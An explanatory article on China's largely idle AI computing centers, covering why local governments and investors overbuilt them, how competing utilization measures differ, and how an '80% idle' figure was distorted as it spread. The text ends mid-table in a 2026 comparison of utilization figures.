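# China's idle intelligent computing centers and the argument that AI compute was overbuilt

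## Why China built hundreds of intelligent computing centers, and how their use is measured

An intelligent computing center (智算中心) is a data center whose main equipment is AI accelerator chips. Chinese local governments, telecom operators, internet companies and private investors built or announced hundreds of them in 2023 and 2024, after ChatGPT set off a worldwide rush into large language models. Many of the centers later stood idle. Critics concluded that investment in AI compute (computing capacity for AI) had outgrown paying demand, and some said the same of AI investment worldwide. Others blame a structural mismatch, arguing that total demand is strong but the idle capacity is the wrong kind, in the wrong place or badly run. Much of the dispute depends on who built the centers, what they hoped to gain, and what a "utilization rate" measures.

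### What the centers are and how they earn money

An ordinary data center runs on central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors behind websites, databases and payment systems. An intelligent computing center also has CPUs, but it does most of its computing on accelerators, chips such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend that perform many simple calculations at once. The Chinese industry calls an accelerator a card and measures a center's size in cards, so a "thousand-card" center has about 1,000 accelerators. The official definition comes from the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and five other state bodies issued in 2023. The definition covers software as well as hardware, describing a center as a facility that provides the compute, data and algorithms people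 need to develop, train and run AI models.

Most centers make their money by renting out cards. Leasing them to companies that train AI models was a core strategy for the newest generation of centers, TechSpot wrote in its summary of an investigation by MIT Technology Review. The state research institute CAICT surveyed operators for its report on putting AI infrastructure to use, *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025). It found that they usually quote large-scale training by the server-month. They usually quote inference, which runs a finished model to answer users, and smaller adjustments to existing models by the card-hour, meaning one card for one hour. *Shifting Dynamics in AI Computing Power* (Sun, 2024) reports that a training customer typically wants 64, 128 or 256 servers of eight cards each. One such contract can fill a thousand-card center for months and leave it empty when it ends.

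The longer a server sits idle, the longer its owner takes to recover the purchase price. In *H200 price rises to 140,000 yuan/month*, the price-reporting firm SMM listed an eight-card H100 server in Zhejiang province at 76,000 yuan a month in August 2026, with a one-year minimum lease. That is about 13 yuan per card-hour. Sun put the gray-market price of an H100 system in late 2024 at around 2.3 million yuan. A buyer who paid that much and collected the 2026 rent would need 30 months of unbroken rental to recover the purchase price, before electricity, staff and interest, and five years if the server was rented only half the time. Zhang Yunquan, a member of China's national political advisory body whom Sun cites, puts the working life of a center at five to ten years.

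### The boom of 2023 and 2024

Sixth Tone's *Can China's Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?* dates the start of the rush to March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and its takeoff to April, as companies raced to stockpile chips. Chinese firms large and small set out to train their own models in what the industry called the "battle of the hundred models". Sun reports that the internet regulator had approved 188 generative AI models for public service by October 2024.

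Fear of US chip controls made the buying more frantic. Washington had barred sales of Nvidia's best AI chips to China in 2022, and Chinese buyers turned to the A800 and H800, slower versions that Nvidia made to comply. In August 2023 a planner at a leading Chinese technology company described paying 1.5 to 2 times Nvidia's official prices and buying up scattered stocks from small distributors, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained*. In October 2023 Washington barred those versions too. Server distributors then told the business magazine Caijing that prices often reached four to five times the official level, according to a translation by the newsletter Geopolitechs. Buyers who expected supply to get worse had good reason to buy chips in 2023 whether or not they had a use for them, so some of that year's apparent demand for computing was stockpiling.

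The state had meanwhile been encouraging data centers for reasons that predate ChatGPT. Eastern Data, Western Computing (东数西算), a national program launched in 2022, moves data centers from the crowded coast toward western regions with cheap power. It designates eight hub regions containing ten clusters. Four hubs are in Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia, and the other four are around Beijing, the Yangtze River Delta, the Pearl River Delta and Chengdu–Chongqing. Sixth Tone cites an official cost estimate of up to 400 billion yuan ($56 billion) and notes that spending on this scale attracted speculators as well as state firms. *The Mirror Scarcity* (2026), from the University of Washington, helps explain the program by contrasting a United States short of electricity with a China that has plenty of it but lacks chips. Cheap power helps a data center, but it still needs chips and customers.

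Central planners had a fairly small number of AI centers in mind. MIIT's plan set targets of 30 intelligent computing centers in 2023, 40 in 2024 and 50 in 2025. Data Center Knowledge's *China’s Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* (2024) set the 2025 target against an estimate that builders already had 70 new centers under construction. Other counts run far higher:

- **Over 250 centers by June 2024.** This is a count of centers that builders had finished or were still building. Liu (2024), in *智能算力年增速达65% 中国智算中心建设提速*, a China News Service report on the pace of construction, credits it to China Telecom's research institute. Che, in *China sees glut of AI data centres*, credits the same number to the government-backed consultancy CCID and applies it to "internet data centres", a looser category.
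- **Over 500 projects in 2023–24.** This is a count of announcements. Sixth Tone places them at the height of the boom, from late 2023 to early 2024. AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025), another summary of the MIT Technology Review investigation, puts completed centers at 150 or more.
- **791 tenders in the first half of 2024.** Sun reports this figure, a rise of 407% on the year before. Yet the commentator 赛格大道 (2026), in *全国500座智算中心*, an essay on the country's 500 centers, finds only 458 tendered projects in the whole of 2024. One project can issue several tenders, for the building, the servers and the cooling, which may explain the gap.

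All of these figures count centers regardless of size, so China Mobile's 18,000-card center in Harbin counts the same as a county's server room. The gap between the planners' 50 centers and the reported 250 probably reflects different definitions of a center as well as real excess, since MIIT's plan gives no minimum size.

### Who paid for them

Caijing sorted the builders into three groups and estimated what each would spend in 2024 (ChinaTalk gives the figures in English). Internet companies were the biggest spenders. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had capital expenditure of 50.44 billion yuan in the first half of the year, up 121.6%, and Caijing projected over 130 billion yuan for the full year if the trend held. These figures cover all three companies' total capital spending, which Caijing uses as a proxy for computing investment. They exclude ByteDance and Huawei, which do not publish comparable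 accounts.

State telecom operators began moving money from 5G networks into computing in 2023. China Mobile planned to spend 47.5 billion yuan on computing and China Telecom 37 billion, a total of 84.5 billion that includes no figure for China Unicom. In April 2024 China Mobile opened a tender for nearly 8,000 AI servers. *运营商启动新一轮集采 AI服务器需求旺盛* (Yang, 2024), a newspaper report on the operators' purchasing, called it the largest single purchase of its kind in the industry at the time.

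Caijing found at least 30 tenders from local governments and state firms between January and mid-October 2024, worth at least 27.5 billion yuan. This is the weakest of the estimates. Che reports that in May 2024 Jixi, an old coal-mining city in the far northeast, signed a deal for a 14 billion yuan data center. That deal alone equals about half of Caijing's national total, so either Caijing's count is missing a great deal or cities announced many projects that they never put out to tender. Taken at face value, this group accounts for about 11% of the 242 billion yuan across the three groups. The share matters for the overbuild critique because a city's empty server hall is poor evidence of how Alibaba or Tencent used a far larger sum.

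Companies from other industries also entered the business. The Caijing article that Geopolitechs translated describes makers of monosodium glutamate, dyes, textiles and chemicals that had falling revenues and thin margins, and expected better margins from leasing out servers. Their share prices jumped, and regulators sent inquiries. Jinji Industrial, a dye maker, announced a computing network of 10,000 petaflops, or 10 EFLOPS (one EFLOPS is a billion billion operations a second), and a plan to buy 150 Nvidia servers for 312 million yuan. Yicai Global's *China’s Jinji Industrial Surges on USD130 Million Deal* reports that US export rules held up the purchase and that the company had nearly 500 petaflops in place. Yicai Global's *China’s Glory View Soars After Securing USD99.6 Million Computing Deal* reports that Jinji and Lotus Holdings, the monosodium glutamate maker, both later ended large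 leasing contracts because they could not get chips and servers. Some of the announced capacity was therefore never built.

### Why a city builds without customers

A private company that builds a computing center and can't rent out its cards loses money and eventually stops building. Local governments had reasons to build anyway, and a mid-tier city could afford the sums involved: 450 million yuan for a center in Nanchang, 480 million in Changchun, and 1.77 billion in Qingdao.

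赛格大道 favors career incentives as the explanation. Beijing wants the country to be self-sufficient in computing power, but officials find it harder to show their superiors that capability than a computing center, which has an investment total, a number of racks, a capacity in petaflops and an opening ceremony. Superiors therefore judge officials by what they have built, while companies track card-hours, rack occupancy and the cost of serving users, and nothing reliably connects the two sets of numbers. On this view, an empty center can be a sign that local officials did what their superiors rewarded. The essay is commentary and quotes no rules for assessing officials, but public boasts fit its argument well. For example, Lian (2026), writing in a newspaper of the national statistics bureau, presents Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, as a success on the basis of its 125,000 petaflops of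 capacity, 96% of it for AI.

Local governments also had a financial reason to build, because the property slump took away much of the income they had long relied on from selling land to developers. They now see AI infrastructure as a replacement for real estate and use subsidies and special bonds to build it, according to Caixin's commentary *For China's Local Governments, AI Won't Replace Real Estate* (2026). The commentary calls the hoped-for loop of investment, growth and tax revenue a mirage. Many cities also issue compute vouchers, which pay part of a company's bill for renting cards. The news site Huanqiu found one southern city offering up to 10 million yuan a year per company and some large cities in the Yangtze River Delta covering as much as half the cost. Hohhot budgets 50 million yuan a year for vouchers. A government that builds a center and issues vouchers is paying for the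 supply and part of the demand. Caijing warned in early 2024 that some centers might need such support indefinitely.

Suppliers also had an interest in getting centers built. In April 2024 Shan Zhiguang, a director at the State Information Center, a research body under China's main planning agency, warned that many places were rushing to build because of suppliers' sales agendas rather than market demand. He told the newspaper 21st Century Business Herald that demand was still limited because large models had yet to produce a "killer application", and that building too much too early could create a glut. Che, who reports the warning, also describes tacit orders to favor Chinese chips in government-backed projects, which must have made local governments attractive customers for Chinese chip sellers. A technical expert quoted by Sun complains that Huawei worked hard to get centers built before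 users were ready for its chips. Companies from other industries sold to local governments too. Tang (2024), in *China’s Hongxin Gains as Unit Inks USD207.6 Million AI Computing Server Supply*, reports that a maker of flexible circuit boards won a 1.5 billion yuan order for AI servers from a local government in Gansu.

There is a reasonable case for building the centers before demand arrives. Officials told Caijing that they hoped the centers would attract companies and skilled people and help upgrade local industry. A city can rationally accept low rental income from a facility that brings in taxpayers, as it does with a road, but this depends on the companies coming. Guo Liang, a chief engineer at CAICT, told Liu in September 2024 that national policy favors building infrastructure moderately ahead of need, but not blindly, and that a center local industry does not use will do little for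 the local economy.

Beijing encouraged the rush but also tried to restrain it. In its 2023 plan, MIIT called for closer scrutiny of new projects in areas where fewer than half the racks had equipment, and in December 2023 the planning agency and other ministries ruled out large data centers outside the national hubs and clusters. Local governments found ways around these limits. Huanqiu describes cities that let private firms take the lead in building, and others where state companies buy servers without formally building a center.

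### Three measures of use

Reports about idle centers rely on three different measures, often under the single word "utilization".

The rack occupancy rate (上架率) is the share of a data center's racks that have equipment installed, whether or not the equipment is switched on. A new hall built with room for growth starts near zero, even if its prospects are good.

The card-hour use rate divides the card-hours that customers used by the card-hours that the center supplied. It comes closest to measuring demand, but "used" can mean either that a customer rented the card or that the card was running. The distinction matters in China, where some model developers hoarded computing power. Cards they rented but left idle count as used only under the first definition. The rate also counts card-hours subsidized by vouchers the same as those that customers paid for in full.

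GPU utilization describes how heavily a center loads its graphics processing units, the most common kind of accelerator. Sources define it differently. Monitoring software often reports the share of time a chip is doing anything. Engineers who train models prefer a stricter measure, model FLOPS utilization, which is the number of calculations a training run performs per second divided by the number the chips could perform in theory. CAICT considers 40–50% rather good by this measure. Cards spend much of their time waiting for data from other cards, and Sun reports that a brief network fault can cut GPU utilization by half. A figure of 40% may therefore come from a well-run center with every card rented.

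A hypothetical center shows how much the three measures can differ. It has 200 racks, 160 of them filled with servers, storage and network equipment. The servers hold 1,000 cards, which are available 24 hours a day for a 30-day month. One customer rents 300 cards for the whole month and keeps them busy training a model.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rack occupancy rate | 160 equipped racks ÷ 200 racks | 80% |
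| Card-hour use rate | 216,000 card-hours used ÷ 720,000 supplied | 30% |
| GPU utilization (model FLOPS utilization) | Speed reached on the 300 rented cards ÷ their theoretical speed | 40% |

The mayor can correctly say that the center is 80% full, while a reporter correctly says that 70% of its cards are idle and the customer's engineers are content with 40% of the theoretical speed from the cards in use. Multiplying the 30% of cards in use by that 40% shows that the center delivered 12% of its nameplate capacity, the speed all its chips could reach in theory. Only the 30% bears directly on whether the operator built too much, because even a perfectly managed center with no spare cards would fall well short of its nameplate capacity.

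Another problem is that the best-known card-hour figure for China probably leaves out many of the country's cards, perhaps including those that the internet companies keep for themselves. The figure, from the technology outlet TMTPost, puts supply in the first half of 2024 at 1.7 billion card-hours, of which customers used about a third. (Sun's English version mistakenly gives the supply as "1.7 billion GPUs".) Roughly 390,000 cards could supply that many card-hours over the 4,368 hours of that half-year, but Caijing's cautious estimate is that China added a million AI chips in 2024 alone.

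Utilization figures for one kind of equipment are also sometimes applied to another. Che, citing a State Information Center report, says that companies' privately held servers use less than 5% of their CPU capacity. ChinaTalk's digest of TMTPost also puts the utilization of "privatized computing resources" at no more than 5%, but in a discussion of AI chips. Both figures probably come from the same report, in which case a measurement of ordinary processors has been presented as one of AI centers.

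### Why EFLOPS totals do not compare

National totals of computing capacity depend not only on the number of chips but also on the numerical precision at which their speed is measured. Computers can store a number in 32 binary digits (FP32) or, less precisely, in 16 (FP16), which is precise enough for AI work. An Nvidia A100 card can reach about 19.5 trillion operations a second at standard 32-bit precision and 312 trillion at 16-bit. A center with a thousand of these cards can therefore be rated at either 0.02 or 0.31 EFLOPS.

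Chinese sources often don't state the numerical precision behind their compute figures. MIIT's plan defines an EFLOPS without mentioning it. Yang reports that the ministry counted 70 EFLOPS of intelligent compute at the end of 2023, and that the market research firm IDC forecast 1,117 EFLOPS by 2027. The article describes IDC's forecast as more "radical" than the government's target of 105 EFLOPS for 2025. But the forecast assumes growth of 33.9% a year from 2022, which implies a starting figure of about 260 EFLOPS, nearly four times what the ministry counted a year later. IDC and the ministry evidently measured compute differently, so the forecast may be no more ambitious than the target.

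Growth in capacity is also hard to measure because sources count compute differently. Liu reports 76 EFLOPS of intelligent compute in June 2024, up 65% in a year, without stating the numerical precision. CAICT reports 788 EFLOPS in June 2025 and specifies FP16. Treating these figures as one series would give a false tenfold increase in twelve months and exaggerate the evidence of overbuilding. Sources also differ in which machines they include. An earlier national total of 135 EFLOPS, in CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index*, covers general-purpose computing in servers but leaves out personal computers and phones.

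## The first reports of idle centers, 2024 to March 2025

Chinese journalists were writing about idle AI data centers during the building boom. In late 2023, according to Data Center Knowledge, the outlet AI Technology Review complained that the industry had "blindly advanced" construction and overestimated demand, leaving servers idle and some centers closed. Most foreign readers heard of the problem only in March 2025, when MIT Technology Review wrote that up to 80% of newly built computing resources were unused. The evidence published between those two reports ranges from a national estimate of card-hours to guesses by people in the rental trade.

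### Falling rents and empty cards

The first solid evidence was a fall in rental prices. In October 2024 the Chinese technology site 36Kr reported that an eight-card H100 server rented for about 75,000 yuan a month, down from 120,000–180,000 early in the year. KrASIA's *Nvidia GPU rentals drop sharply, but experts say no cause for panic*, an English version of the article, gives these as rents per card. That can't be right, because at 75,000 yuan a month the rent would cover the card's price in about four months.

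An industry veteran told 36Kr that the fall was natural, since rents for a typical chip drop by about 80% over five years and the H100 had been out for two. At a steady rate, that would mean a drop of about a quarter in ten months, but H100 rents fell by 38–58%. The veteran's explanation fits better over the full two years since the chip's release, when the same rate would produce a 47% drop. Scarcity may have kept rents high until early 2024, delaying a decline that then happened quickly.

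Rents were falling outside China too. In *$2 H100s*, Cheah, who runs Featherless, a company that hosts language models, advised readers not to buy the chip because its rent had dropped from $8 an hour to $2. The software developer Willison (2024) was recommending the analysis by 11 October. Chinese rents work out to about $4.40 per card-hour at their peak and $1.80 in October. Some of the slump was therefore worldwide, and Cheah's explanations (companies reselling computing time they had reserved, fewer new developers of large models, more adapting of open models) have nothing to do with Chinese local government. But export controls should have made these chips more expensive in China than elsewhere. ChinaTalk notes that in September 2024 they were cheaper to rent there than in the United States, which points to some weakness specific to China.

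Two long Chinese articles followed in November. Caijing used company accounts, tenders and interviews to report a local surplus of computing power, worst in the clusters of state telecom operators and local governments. TMTPost gave the only national figure, reporting that customers used 560 million of the 1.7 billion card-hours on offer in the first half of 2024, or about 32%.

That figure is low, but it does not mean 68% of the investment was wasted. TMTPost considered 40–60% reasonable for a public cloud service and 25–40% usual for a government one, although those ranges may describe ordinary servers. Use can also differ widely between owners. If half the cards belonged to cloud companies that kept 50% of them in use, the other half would have averaged about 16%. Sun cautions that there is no agreed figure for vacancy or waste.

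On 20 December 36Kr published more figures that suggest such a divide. Its industry sources estimated, without a survey, that centers had rented out 20–30% of their cards, and some centers only about 10%. A month later, in Wallstreetcn's *The Hidden World of China's Computing Power* (2025), Wang Wei, the chief technology officer of the cloud software company ZStack, said that many cards had never been unboxed. TMTPost's figure may well exclude such cards, since a boxed card supplies no card-hours.

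Wallstreetcn also quotes Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, as saying that the country's utilization rate is only 30%. The article gives this figure alongside a report that OpenAI reached 32–36% when it trained GPT-4, which measures how fast the chips ran while in use, not how many were rented. Unless Wu meant card-hours, his figure matches the other two only by coincidence.

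### How "20–30% rented" became "80% idle"

MIT Technology Review published its investigation on 26 March 2025. Its reporter interviewed contractors, project managers and an executive at a GPU server company, and found that most operators were struggling to stay in business. The magazine credited the 80% figure to Chinese outlets, including 36Kr, not to these interviews.

In 36Kr's main range, centers had rented out 20–30% of their cards, which left 70–80% without a renter, so "up to 80%" fairly describes the bottom of that range. It leaves out the better centers in the range and the worst centers outside it, which had about 90% of their cards unrented. More importantly, the estimate covered only cards at rental businesses, while the "up to 80%" claim is about "newly built computing resources" in general. Internet companies bought a large share of China's new chips for their own use, and a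 card that Alibaba uses itself is not idle just because it has no renter.

Later summaries made the claim stronger. TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* keeps the words "up to" in its summary but omits them from its subheading, which presents an upper limit as a measured figure. Wccftech's *Has the AI Data Center Bubble Popped in China* says that "more than 80%" of China's AI computing resources are idle, which turns the upper limit into a lower one and drops the restriction to new equipment.

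JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), a report on competition between the United States and China, cites MIT Technology Review for an estimate that "as many as 80 percent of China's data centers may be sitting idle". The original estimate covered only new AI computing resources. The report's wording refers to all data centers, so a half-empty center could count as idle, and the ordinary data centers that run China's banks and websites are included. The bank used the present tense in May 2026, but the rental estimates date from December 2024.

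JPMorganChase also changed the explanation for the idleness, attributing it to China's limited ability to produce advanced AI server racks. That would mean the buildings stood empty because they lacked machines, but the centers in 36Kr's December article had machines and could not find customers. The bank therefore used a figure about weak demand as evidence of a chip shortage, which has the opposite implication for the argument that compute was overbuilt.

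### The finances of a thousand-card center

How much trouble an owner is in depends on the rent as well as the share of cards rented. According to 36Kr's December article, a center of 128 H100 servers, or 1,024 cards, costs 350 million yuan to set up and 50 million yuan a year to run, and each server rents for 75,000 yuan a month.

If all 128 servers are rented all year at 75,000 yuan a month each, the center takes in about 115 million yuan. At 20% rented it takes in 23 million, which is 27 million short of its 50 million in running costs. It has to rent out about 43% of its servers to cover those costs. At the earlier peak rent of 180,000 yuan, full revenue would be 276 million, and renting out 20% of the servers would bring in 55 million, just covering the running costs.

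| Monthly rent per server | Share rented | Revenue per year | Left after running costs | Years to recover 350 million yuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180,000 yuan | 60% | 166 million | 116 million | 3 |
| 180,000 yuan | 20% | 55 million | 5 million | 66 |
| 75,000 yuan | 100% | 115 million | 65 million | 5.4 |
| 75,000 yuan | 60% | 69 million | 19 million | 18 |
| 75,000 yuan | 20% | 23 million | −27 million | never |

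Falling rents did about as much damage as empty machines, though the comparison depends on the starting rent. A center that planned on a rent of 180,000 yuan with 60% of its machines rented would lose 97 million yuan a year in revenue if only the rent fell, to 75,000 yuan, and 111 million if only the share rented fell, to 20%. With a starting rent of 120,000 yuan, the lower end of the range in early 2024, the same falls to 75,000 yuan and 20% would reduce annual revenue by 41 million and 74 million yuan. Falling rents hurt well-run centers as well as badly run ones, and utilization figures don't show them.

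Switching off the idle servers would not have saved much. An eight-card H100 server draws roughly 10 kilowatts at full load, and JPMorganChase puts China's average power price at $0.08 per kilowatt-hour. At that price, electricity for all 128 servers running at full load would cost between six and seven million yuan a year, excluding cooling. Most of the 50 million must therefore go to other expenses, which the owner pays with or without customers.

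36Kr's source said that a center 60% rented would need seven years or more to recover its costs, but 36Kr's own inputs give 18 years. To get seven years, the rent would have to be about 108,000 yuan, or the running costs about 19 million. The source may have been thinking of early 2024 rents. 36Kr's October article includes an estimate that an H100 center can take over five years to break even, which matches the table only if every server is rented all the time.

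Another expert in the KrASIA version thought that selling AI services along with the cards could shorten the payback period on hardware to as little as two years. To do that, this center would need revenue of 225 million yuan a year, nearly twice what all its servers could earn in rent. Resale prices were also falling. Sun reports that the gray-market price of an H100 system once passed 3 million yuan but had dropped to around 2.3 million by November 2024, so even an unused server bought at the peak had lost nearly a quarter of its value.

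### Why the cards had no customers

The retreat from training fits the timing better than the other causes that people in the industry proposed. According to the newspaper Economic Observer, only about 10% of the 188 approved models were still in training by 9 October 2024, nearly half of the developers had moved to building applications, and over 30% of the models had shown no further progress. ChinaTalk warns that TMTPost's Chinese article gives no source for these numbers, though Sun's English version names the newspaper.

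The count is of models, not card-hours, so a few surviving developers could in principle have used more compute than all the others had. But that would not have helped most rental centers. Hong Rui, co-founder of the computing company Turing New Intelligent Computing, told Wallstreetcn that developers often need more than 10,000 cards for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Many early centers had bought equipment suited to pre-training but were too small to do it, with only a few dozen to a couple of hundred machines.

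Hong dates the change of mood to around June 2024, when it became clear that spending more on pre-training might not bring the expected returns. Kai-Fu Lee's startup 01.AI kept pre-training but stopped pursuing the largest models. Caijing adds that Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu had also slowed down, because their models were approaching GPT-4 and they had no clear next target.

Inference was growing quickly but had not filled the gap. Between May and August 2024, Baidu's daily use of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, rose from 250 billion to 1 trillion, and ByteDance reported tenfold growth, according to ChinaTalk. Little of this growth would have reached a provincial rental center. ByteDance ordered about 230,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, by the research firm Omdia's estimate, and could serve its users from its own cards. Smaller companies did rent, but Liu Jingqian,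 head of China Telecom's large-model team, described their inference work as short-term and "tidal". Some centers that had long rented out cards in large blocks began letting customers take a few cards for a few hours, according to one of 36Kr's sources.

For most of the inference that people were buying in 2024, a remote center's small size and poor service were probably bigger obstacles than its location. Helen Fang, head of industrial research at HSBC, told Che that the idle government-backed centers tended to be far from the largest cities or too small for mainstream demand. Yue Kun, a Huawei vice president, said that inference has to be near its users, with a delay of 5–10 milliseconds. A signal takes about 20 milliseconds to cross 2,000 kilometers of optical fiber and return, which is too slow for some industrial uses but hardly matters to someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's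 answer.

The scattering of cards explains the shortage of large clusters better than it explains idleness. An Lin, a research director at Alibaba Cloud, distinguished two kinds of cluster that had 10,000 cards only on paper. In a "fake" cluster, the cards are spread over several data centers and can't work together on one model. In a "pseudo" cluster, they are all in one building, but the owner divides them among different models. A pseudo cluster may be fully occupied, and the cards in a fake one can still run inference or train smaller models. A developer might therefore find no suitable cluster despite the many cards in the country, but the cards stayed idle only because smaller jobs were also lacking.

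Chinese chips made matters worse for some owners. Caijing judged them usable but not yet good to use, and gave them as one reason that clusters owned by operators and local governments suffered most. A former manager at the AI company SenseTime told Che that Chinese GPUs work only with certain models, so a customer who wants to train or use a foreign model needs Nvidia cards. But Chinese chips can't be the main cause. By Caijing's estimate, 70% of the AI chips that China added in 2024 came from Nvidia, and the loss-making center that 36Kr described was full of Nvidia H100s, which Chinese developers had been desperate to get a year earlier. An industry insider close to the government told Sun that clusters with either kind of chip were underused.

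Many owners also did not know how to run a center. A technical expert told TMTPost that speculators from outside the industry had put equipment into "a random data center" without solving problems such as stability and fault tolerance. Liu Miao, an IBM veteran now in the AI computing business, put the average failure rate of newly installed equipment at 10–20%. He also said that a center takes 12–24 months to build and that the industry's needs may change in that time, a problem even for competent owners. A city that ordered a small training center in early 2023 opened it just as small developers were giving up training.

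Some idle cards probably had potential users who didn't know about them. In late 2024 local governments and cloud companies began discussing deals under which the companies would rent out the governments' unused cards. "We didn't even know there were so many GPUs in the country," one insider told TMTPost. The talks support the structural-mismatch account at least partly, because a cloud company would have no reason to take on cards that nobody could use. It would also have had little reason to pay much for them while rents were falling.

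### DeepSeek R1 came after the slump

Several accounts from 2025 blame the idle centers on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose R1 model, released in January 2025, roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at much lower cost. According to Sixth Tone, the industry was thriving until DeepSeek's efficient model reduced the need for data centers and led other companies to pull back from developing their own models.

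R1 can't have started the slump, which began before its release. H100 rents had roughly halved by October 2024, TMTPost's 32% figure covers the first half of that year, and 36Kr published its sources' estimates a month before R1 came out. Sixth Tone supports its case with the Economic Observer's finding that only 10% of developers were still investing in large-scale training, but the newspaper had reported that figure in October 2024, also before R1.

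R1 could still have deepened the slump. Any company can download and run the model, so small developers had even less reason to train their own, and investors had a new reason to doubt that AI needed so many chips. But a good free model also raises demand for inference, because more companies run it. And DeepSeek's own chief executive had repeatedly said that a lack of compute was holding the company back.

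### A gap expected to close by mid-2025

Beijing took the reports of waste seriously. According to TMTPost, the planning agency stopped granting new data centers the energy quotas they need, with possible exceptions for those that used Chinese chips and were in a national hub. This limited construction, but it also steered new projects toward Chinese chips, which Caijing had blamed for some of the idleness. The industry ministry approved trials of cloud services in six cities to make better use of small, scattered centers. Some local governments began to set demand requirements in their contracts. Dezhou, in Shandong province, required the contractor for a center worth about 200 million yuan to operate it for at least five years and earn a minimum revenue from it each year.

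Cloud companies and some telecom operators told Caijing that computing power was "sufficient in the short term, but insufficient in the long term". On this view, there was a surplus because demand had paused between two waves. Companies had finished training models to match GPT-4, and applications had not yet taken off. The length of the pause would depend on when the race to train the next generation of models began and how fast people took up AI applications. Some technical experts at the technology companies expected it to last until about mid-2025. Liu Jingqian predicted massive demand for inference in 2025, while the data center operator Chindata expected it by 2027.

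Most of these forecasters worked for companies that sell computing power, and they had an obvious interest in calling the surplus temporary. Their argument was still reasonable, since token use was multiplying within months and falling rents made new applications cheaper to run. But they were forecasting total demand, and a surge in inference could fill Alibaba's data centers while leaving a remote center with 200 badly networked servers as empty as before. Even with no idle servers, the owner in 36Kr's example would have needed more than five years at 75,000 yuan a month to recover the original investment.

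## Idle centers alongside a compute shortage, mid-2025 to December 2026

Some industry experts had expected the surplus to end by mid-2025, but the government was still trying to determine its size. Reuters reported in July that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main planning agency, was assessing data centers nationwide. Four sources put utilization at 20–30%, without specifying how it was measured.

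### Tighter rules and more building

The NDRC had already tightened scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March and barred local governments from taking part in small ones. It also wanted new projects to have a purchase agreement for their computing power and to meet a minimum utilization ratio, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. In October 2025 the agency repeated that builders should not, in principle, put large data centers outside the national hubs, according to *警惕算力泡沫* (科技四少, 2026), an essay warning of a compute bubble. The NDRC had announced much the same rule in December 2023, which suggests that the first announcement had not worked.

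Reuters counted over 100 cancelled projects in the 18 months to July 2025, compared with 11 in all of 2023, and took this as a sign of growing concern about returns. But in the procurement documents it reviewed, state investment rose tenfold, from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024, while the annual rate of cancellations rose about sixfold. With so many more projects under way, cancellations would have risen even if officials were no more worried than before.

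Construction continued. The industry ministry counted 2,185 EFLOPS of AI compute in June 2026 (周 and 唐, *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS*, 2026). CAICT's figure for June 2025 was 788 EFLOPS at the same 16-bit precision, so capacity nearly tripled in a year. By the end of September 2026 it had reached 2,592 EFLOPS (新华网, *工信部：9月底我国智能算力规模同比增长146%*, 2026). 赛格大道 cites official figures of more than 500 centers in use and nearly 400 under construction or planned. Small towns are still competing for projects (Chen, *Backlash vs boom*, 2026). One of them, Shatian in the southern city of Dongguan, plans to invest 100 billion yuan in a computing park on a barren island by 2030.

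### Why idle cards are hard to pool

Beijing's main remedy for the idle cards was to sell their computing power through one network. *China unveils plan for unified computing power network* (Gong, 2025) summarizes the industry ministry's plan of May 2025, which called for common standards by 2026 and a national network by 2028. The network was meant to detect available public computing power in real time and let users draw on it much as they would an electricity grid. Reuters reported that the ministry was also working with the three state telecom operators on a platform to sell surplus capacity. Chen Yili, a deputy chief engineer at CAICT, said that users would not need to worry about which chips they were using.

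Computing power is less interchangeable than electricity, because software written for Nvidia's cards needs reworking before it runs on Huawei's. Cards of different makes are also hard to combine on one job. When many cards train a model together, they repeatedly exchange results, so the fast ones wait for the slow ones. Guo (2026), in *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”*, a commentary for the business news outlet Yicai, reports that efficiency falls sharply in such mixed networks. A network can avoid this by sending each whole job to one center with suitable cards, but then several small centers can't replace one large cluster.

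Distance is a smaller obstacle than it seems. CAICT reports that China Unicom trained a model across 300 kilometers at over 95% of the efficiency of a single cluster. This was an operator's trial of new network technology, and an ordinary provincial center would probably do worse. Guo gives delays of up to 100 milliseconds between some regions and Shanghai. A signal could travel through 10,000 kilometers of fiber and back in that time, so most of the delay must come from routing and equipment, which operators can improve. Image and video generation can tolerate such delays even without improvements, since CAICT puts the acceptable limit at about 200 milliseconds, compared with about 50 for text chat.

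The centers also belong to different investors, who have no trusted system for metering computing work and paying one another for it, according to the Economic Daily commentary *“算力荒”“算力躺”并存怎么破* (2026). Card-hours are a poor unit for metering because one card may do several times the work of another.

So far the network mostly tracks what computing resources exist. *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (高 and 向, 2026) reports that at the end of July 2026 a national platform monitored 1.45 million of the country's 2.45 million petaflops of AI compute, or 59%. That month Gao Wen, director of the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory, put the share at 70% of computing resources, according to IT之家's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026). Gao may have used an earlier national total, since 1.45 million petaflops would have been 70% of capacity in about May. He also described this listing of resources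 as the first of three stages.

Sales through such platforms look small. CAICT reported that a platform in Wuxi, near Shanghai, had connected 20 centers with a combined 3,555 petaflops and had served 17 companies for a total of 24 million yuan. The thousand-card center in 36Kr's example would earn about as much in a year by renting out only a fifth of its servers.

### What the new utilization figures measure

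Four figures dominate the discussion in 2026. They come from organizations with different interests, and they measure different things.

| Figure | Origin | What it measures | The originator's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71.4% | Industry ministry, June 2026 | Rack occupancy at all computing facilities | Oversees the industry and promotes its growth |
| 36.8% | CAICT, for 2025 | Card-hour use, 1.4 billion of 3.8 billion | Belongs to the ministry, evaluates centers and promotes the shared network |
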